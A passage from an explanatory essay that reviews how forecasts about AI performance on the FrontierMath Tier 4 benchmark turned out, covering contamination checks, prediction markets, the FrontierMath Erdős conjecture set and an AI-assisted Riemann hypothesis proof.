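OpenAI's models did worse on the problems OpenAI has than on those it doesn't. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI has (18 percent) and 10 of the 20 it doesn't have (50 percent). Epoch AI described this as "no evidence of over-fitting". Two months later, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 (25 percent) and 11 of the 20 (55 percent). Epoch AI notes that the difference for GPT-5.4 Pro is not statistically significant. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100.

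The two groups of problems may not be equally hard, which weakens the comparison. If the held-out problems are easier, the difference in difficulty could hide a small benefit from access. Errors could also hide it. Epoch AI has not said how the 19 faulty problems were divided between the groups, and if most were among OpenAI's 28, every model would have scored lower on that group in v1. Comparing the scores of Google's or Anthropic's models on the two groups would help check this, since neither company has OpenAI's access. If their models also did better on the held-out problems, difficulty or errors would be the likely cause.

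Even without that check, OpenAI's access to problems is a poor explanation for the overall rise. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record in late 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by about two problems on v2. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in the whole private set. Epoch AI removed only seven problems in total during the corrections, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems remained, and GPT-6 Astra solved at least 12 that OpenAI had never been given.

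## What participants predicted and how it turned out

Ken Ono made most of his predictions in an interview with Epoch AI on the first day of the meeting, before o4-mini solved his problem that night. Some were specific enough to check against later events, but others were closer to hopes or used vague words like "good".

### Predictions about the scores

The interviewer asked how long it would take AI to solve the new problems. Ono hoped the score would be zero "for quite some time", but very much doubted that it would still be zero by 2030. Less than eight weeks later, o4-mini solved three of the problems at the July launch. Ono was right about 2030, but that forecast was very safe, since one correct answer in four and a half years would have been enough to confirm it.

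Ono's Tier 4 problem held up better against AI models than the set as a whole. GPT-5.2 was the first model to solve it, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* dates that model's release to 11 December 2025, almost seven months after the meeting.

He also said that most of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were still too difficult for AI. That was true in May 2025, when o4-mini was solving fewer than a fifth of them. When it stopped being true depends on whether one counts every problem that models have solved at least once or only those solved in a single run. Epoch AI found that by October, models had solved 57 percent of FrontierMath problems at least once, but the best single run had solved only 29 percent. In March 2026, Epoch AI reported a single-run score of 50 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1 to 3. The real figure was probably higher, because Epoch AI had not yet corrected the faulty problems.

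Other participants were more pessimistic, fearing that future models would solve the problems o4-mini had nearly solved. They were right, and within sixteen months models had solved every problem in Tier 4, not just the near misses.

### What traders expected

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events, and the prices serve as estimates of probability. On the day Tier 4 launched, a market called *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* opened there for bets on the best single-run score by the end of 2025. In late October, traders gave a 50 percent chance to a score between 10 and 20 percent, and a 28 percent chance to one between 20 and 30 percent. By 13 December, those chances were 61 and 22 percent. These estimates came from only 16 traders.

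The right answer depends on when GPT-5.2 Pro's result came out. If it came out after the year ended, Gemini 3 Pro's 19 percent was the year's best score and the traders' favourite range was correct. But Ullah lists an early GPT-5.2 Pro score of 14 out of 48, or 29 percent, and Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves Breakthrough Performance in Science and Mathematics* reports that on 31 December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted about the model's strength on Tier 4. If the score was public by then, which seems more likely than not, the answer was 20 to 30 percent. The score of 15 out of 48 that Epoch AI announced in January would have fallen in the next range up, which traders had given a 5 percent chance. Each problem is worth about two percentage points, so a forecaster could easily pick the wrong range through bad luck.

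Traders were much further off about 2026. On 9 May, when the best score was about 40 percent, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought the year's best would most likely be between 60 and 80 percent, and they put the chance of 90 percent or more at 4 percent. GPT-6 Astra reached 98 percent in September.

The traders were betting on a faulty test. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 19 of its 48 problems, and a perfect mathematician who lost the point on all 19 would have scored only 29, or 60 percent. The market's rules allow for an updated version of comparable difficulty, but few people could have known in May how much an update would matter.

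### "Tier five"

According to Scientific American, the participants eventually discussed a "tier five" of questions that even the best mathematicians couldn't solve. If AI reached that level, mathematicians might mainly pose questions and work with models the way a professor works with graduate students.

Epoch AI has since built two tests of this kind. It launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026, and the first solution came in March. Each problem asks for something a program can check, such as a particular graph or polynomial. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes three drawbacks of this format. It excludes most open problems, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. The checking programs can also be wrong, and Epoch AI withdrew two problems in July for that reason. Finally, the object a problem asks for may not exist, and Epoch AI estimates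 that 10 to 40 percent of the problems are unsolvable.

FrontierMath Erdős, announced in September 2026, is a set of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. They are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A model succeeds by proving or disproving a conjecture. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures from 652 that were still open. He included only those whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

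Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models worked alone and offline, with a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, while two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable settled none. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, a solution costs about $10,000 in computing.

With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra's total rose to five. One of the additional three is probably the oldest open Erdős problem, from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set's largest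 number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The model first found this proof in the main run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it in the score because it cost $405.

Spending more money did not solve most of the other conjectures. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts together. It had GPT-6 Astra try 56 of the unsolved conjectures two to five times each. All 172 of these attempts, including those in the main run, failed.

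### Solutions outside the tests

A score of 2 out of 68 seems hard to reconcile with that year's news. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. In August, OpenAI announced results on ten more problems.

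Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by Terence Tao, explain why such announcements are hard to compare with a test. Companies announce successes but not failures, so outsiders don't know how many problems a model tried. Companies also often don't disclose the cost or how much mathematicians helped. A solution may rely heavily on existing papers, though that can be equally true in a test.

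A model that solves few of the problems it attempts can still produce many results if it attempts enough of them. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a podcast recorded at the International Congress of Mathematicians that July, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University imagined giving a model 1,000 problems and having it solve 1 percent. That would make ten good papers a year, which he called "a fantastic career in mathematics". But a model with that success rate would score zero on a set of 68 problems about half the time. Unlike the announcements, which show that a model can solve a hard open problem, the test indicates how often to expect a solution.

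FrontierMath Erdős probably understates what the models can do, for two reasons. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on known results that nobody has put into Lean's library. Bloom also picked the conjectures in August 2026 from those still open, after AI had solved many others. For example, the unit distance conjecture could not be one of the 68 because a model had already disproved it. Tier 4 had a similar bias in July 2025, because its writers had already thrown out drafts that o4-mini could solve.

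### The Riemann hypothesis

An interviewer asked Ono whether a human, a human assisted by AI, or an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Ono did not choose one, but said he would like to see a proof in his lifetime. He dreamed of AI finding a pattern that leads to a proof, or at least to something close enough to establish the hypothesis's consequences. He said he did not know whether this could happen, but that maybe it could.

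Eighteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Of the interviewer's three options, a human assisted by AI fits best, though "assisted" may be too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

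Ono gave no date or probability, so his dream can't count as a forecast. But he mostly hoped for less than what happened. He estimated that about a thousand papers from the past 25 years prove results only by assuming the hypothesis, and thought AI might help prove some of those results without it.

In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee that it worked only by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a different fast test that needed no such assumption. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the family that matters for Miller's test, so Miller's test is now guaranteed to work too. Results that assume the hypothesis for other families of L-functions are still conditional.

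### Asok's caution

In July 2025 Asok wrote that caution "seems warranted in extrapolating future research proficiency of models". In the same paragraph he expected reasoning models to keep improving unless they met some unforeseen theoretical obstacle, and they did keep improving. He also reported that people at the meeting generally expected upcoming systems to navigate even obscure literature and do standard computations well, which was also correct.

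The caution is harder to score because it was advice about how to read the evidence and specified no date or level of ability. It was reasonable at the time, since o4-mini had scored low on Tier 4 and models had reached some right answers by solving the wrong problem. But anyone who took it to mean that AI was unlikely to do serious research soon would have been proved wrong within a year, when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

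Bloom had objected to treating the problems on his website as a measure of AI progress, since many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. But he calls the solutions to the unit distance conjecture and two other famous problems "a watershed moment". Kontorovich adds that, a week after the unit distance result, mathematicians used its ideas to settle a version of another well-known question, the sum-product problem. Ono had predicted something close to this when asked where AI would be in three years. He expected a copilot for discovery, like the programs that found new openings in chess.

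### Can AI ask good questions?

Ono rated AI's future effect on mathematical research at seven, maybe eight, on a scale from zero (a pocket calculator) to ten (researchers are obsolete). He did not think researchers would ever be obsolete, "because an AI doesn't know how to generate good questions". He meant questions that drive a theory, not the follow-up questions that chatbots suggest. They are often small questions that shed some light on a problem too hard to attack directly, and a mathematician might ask thirty of them over twenty or thirty years.

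Nobody can score Ono's forecast, because it contains the word "never" and he proposed no test for a good question. But his reason for it has weakened. That same night, o4-mini chose a simpler version of his problem to practise on, which is a modest example of the small questions he described. Long proofs need many more such questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering what the crucial intermediate statements should be "is often much more difficult than proving them". A model that does much of the work on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is very likely discovering some of these statements too. Choosing which problem deserves years of work is a different skill, and FrontierMath Erdős doesn't test it, because Bloom chose the problems.

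In 2026 Ono, by then at the AI company Axiom Math, no longer talked as if people could win the contest. "If our goal is always to stay ahead of AI, we're going to lose," he said in YesPress' *The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine*.

Ravi Vakil, one of the judges in Berkeley, appeared on the Quanta podcast with Akshay Venkatesh, who had contributed to Asok's account. Steven Strogatz, one of the hosts, suggested to them that AI would eventually ask questions mathematicians found interesting and explain mathematics better than people do. Vakil answered that models could already write interesting things. He thought they could improve at anything they had enough examples of, whereas mathematicians train students for situations unlike any they have seen. He offered to bet $20 that no AI would write a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel within three years.

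Vakil was more worried about students. A supervisor could once ask a beginner to prove a known theorem in a slightly different setting, which forced the student to understand why the theorem was true. Models can now do many of these exercises. He also feared that governments and universities would use AI as a pretext for cutting graduate places, and said such cuts had already begun.

Venkatesh saw no reason why a machine couldn't produce mathematics that interested him, and he doubted that proof was the central activity of the subject. He compared his own work to storytelling. He expected mathematicians to carry on even if AI eventually asked questions as interesting as people's. He recalled that when he arrived at graduate school, he met people much better at mathematics than he thought he would ever be, and he was still happy to spend his life on it.
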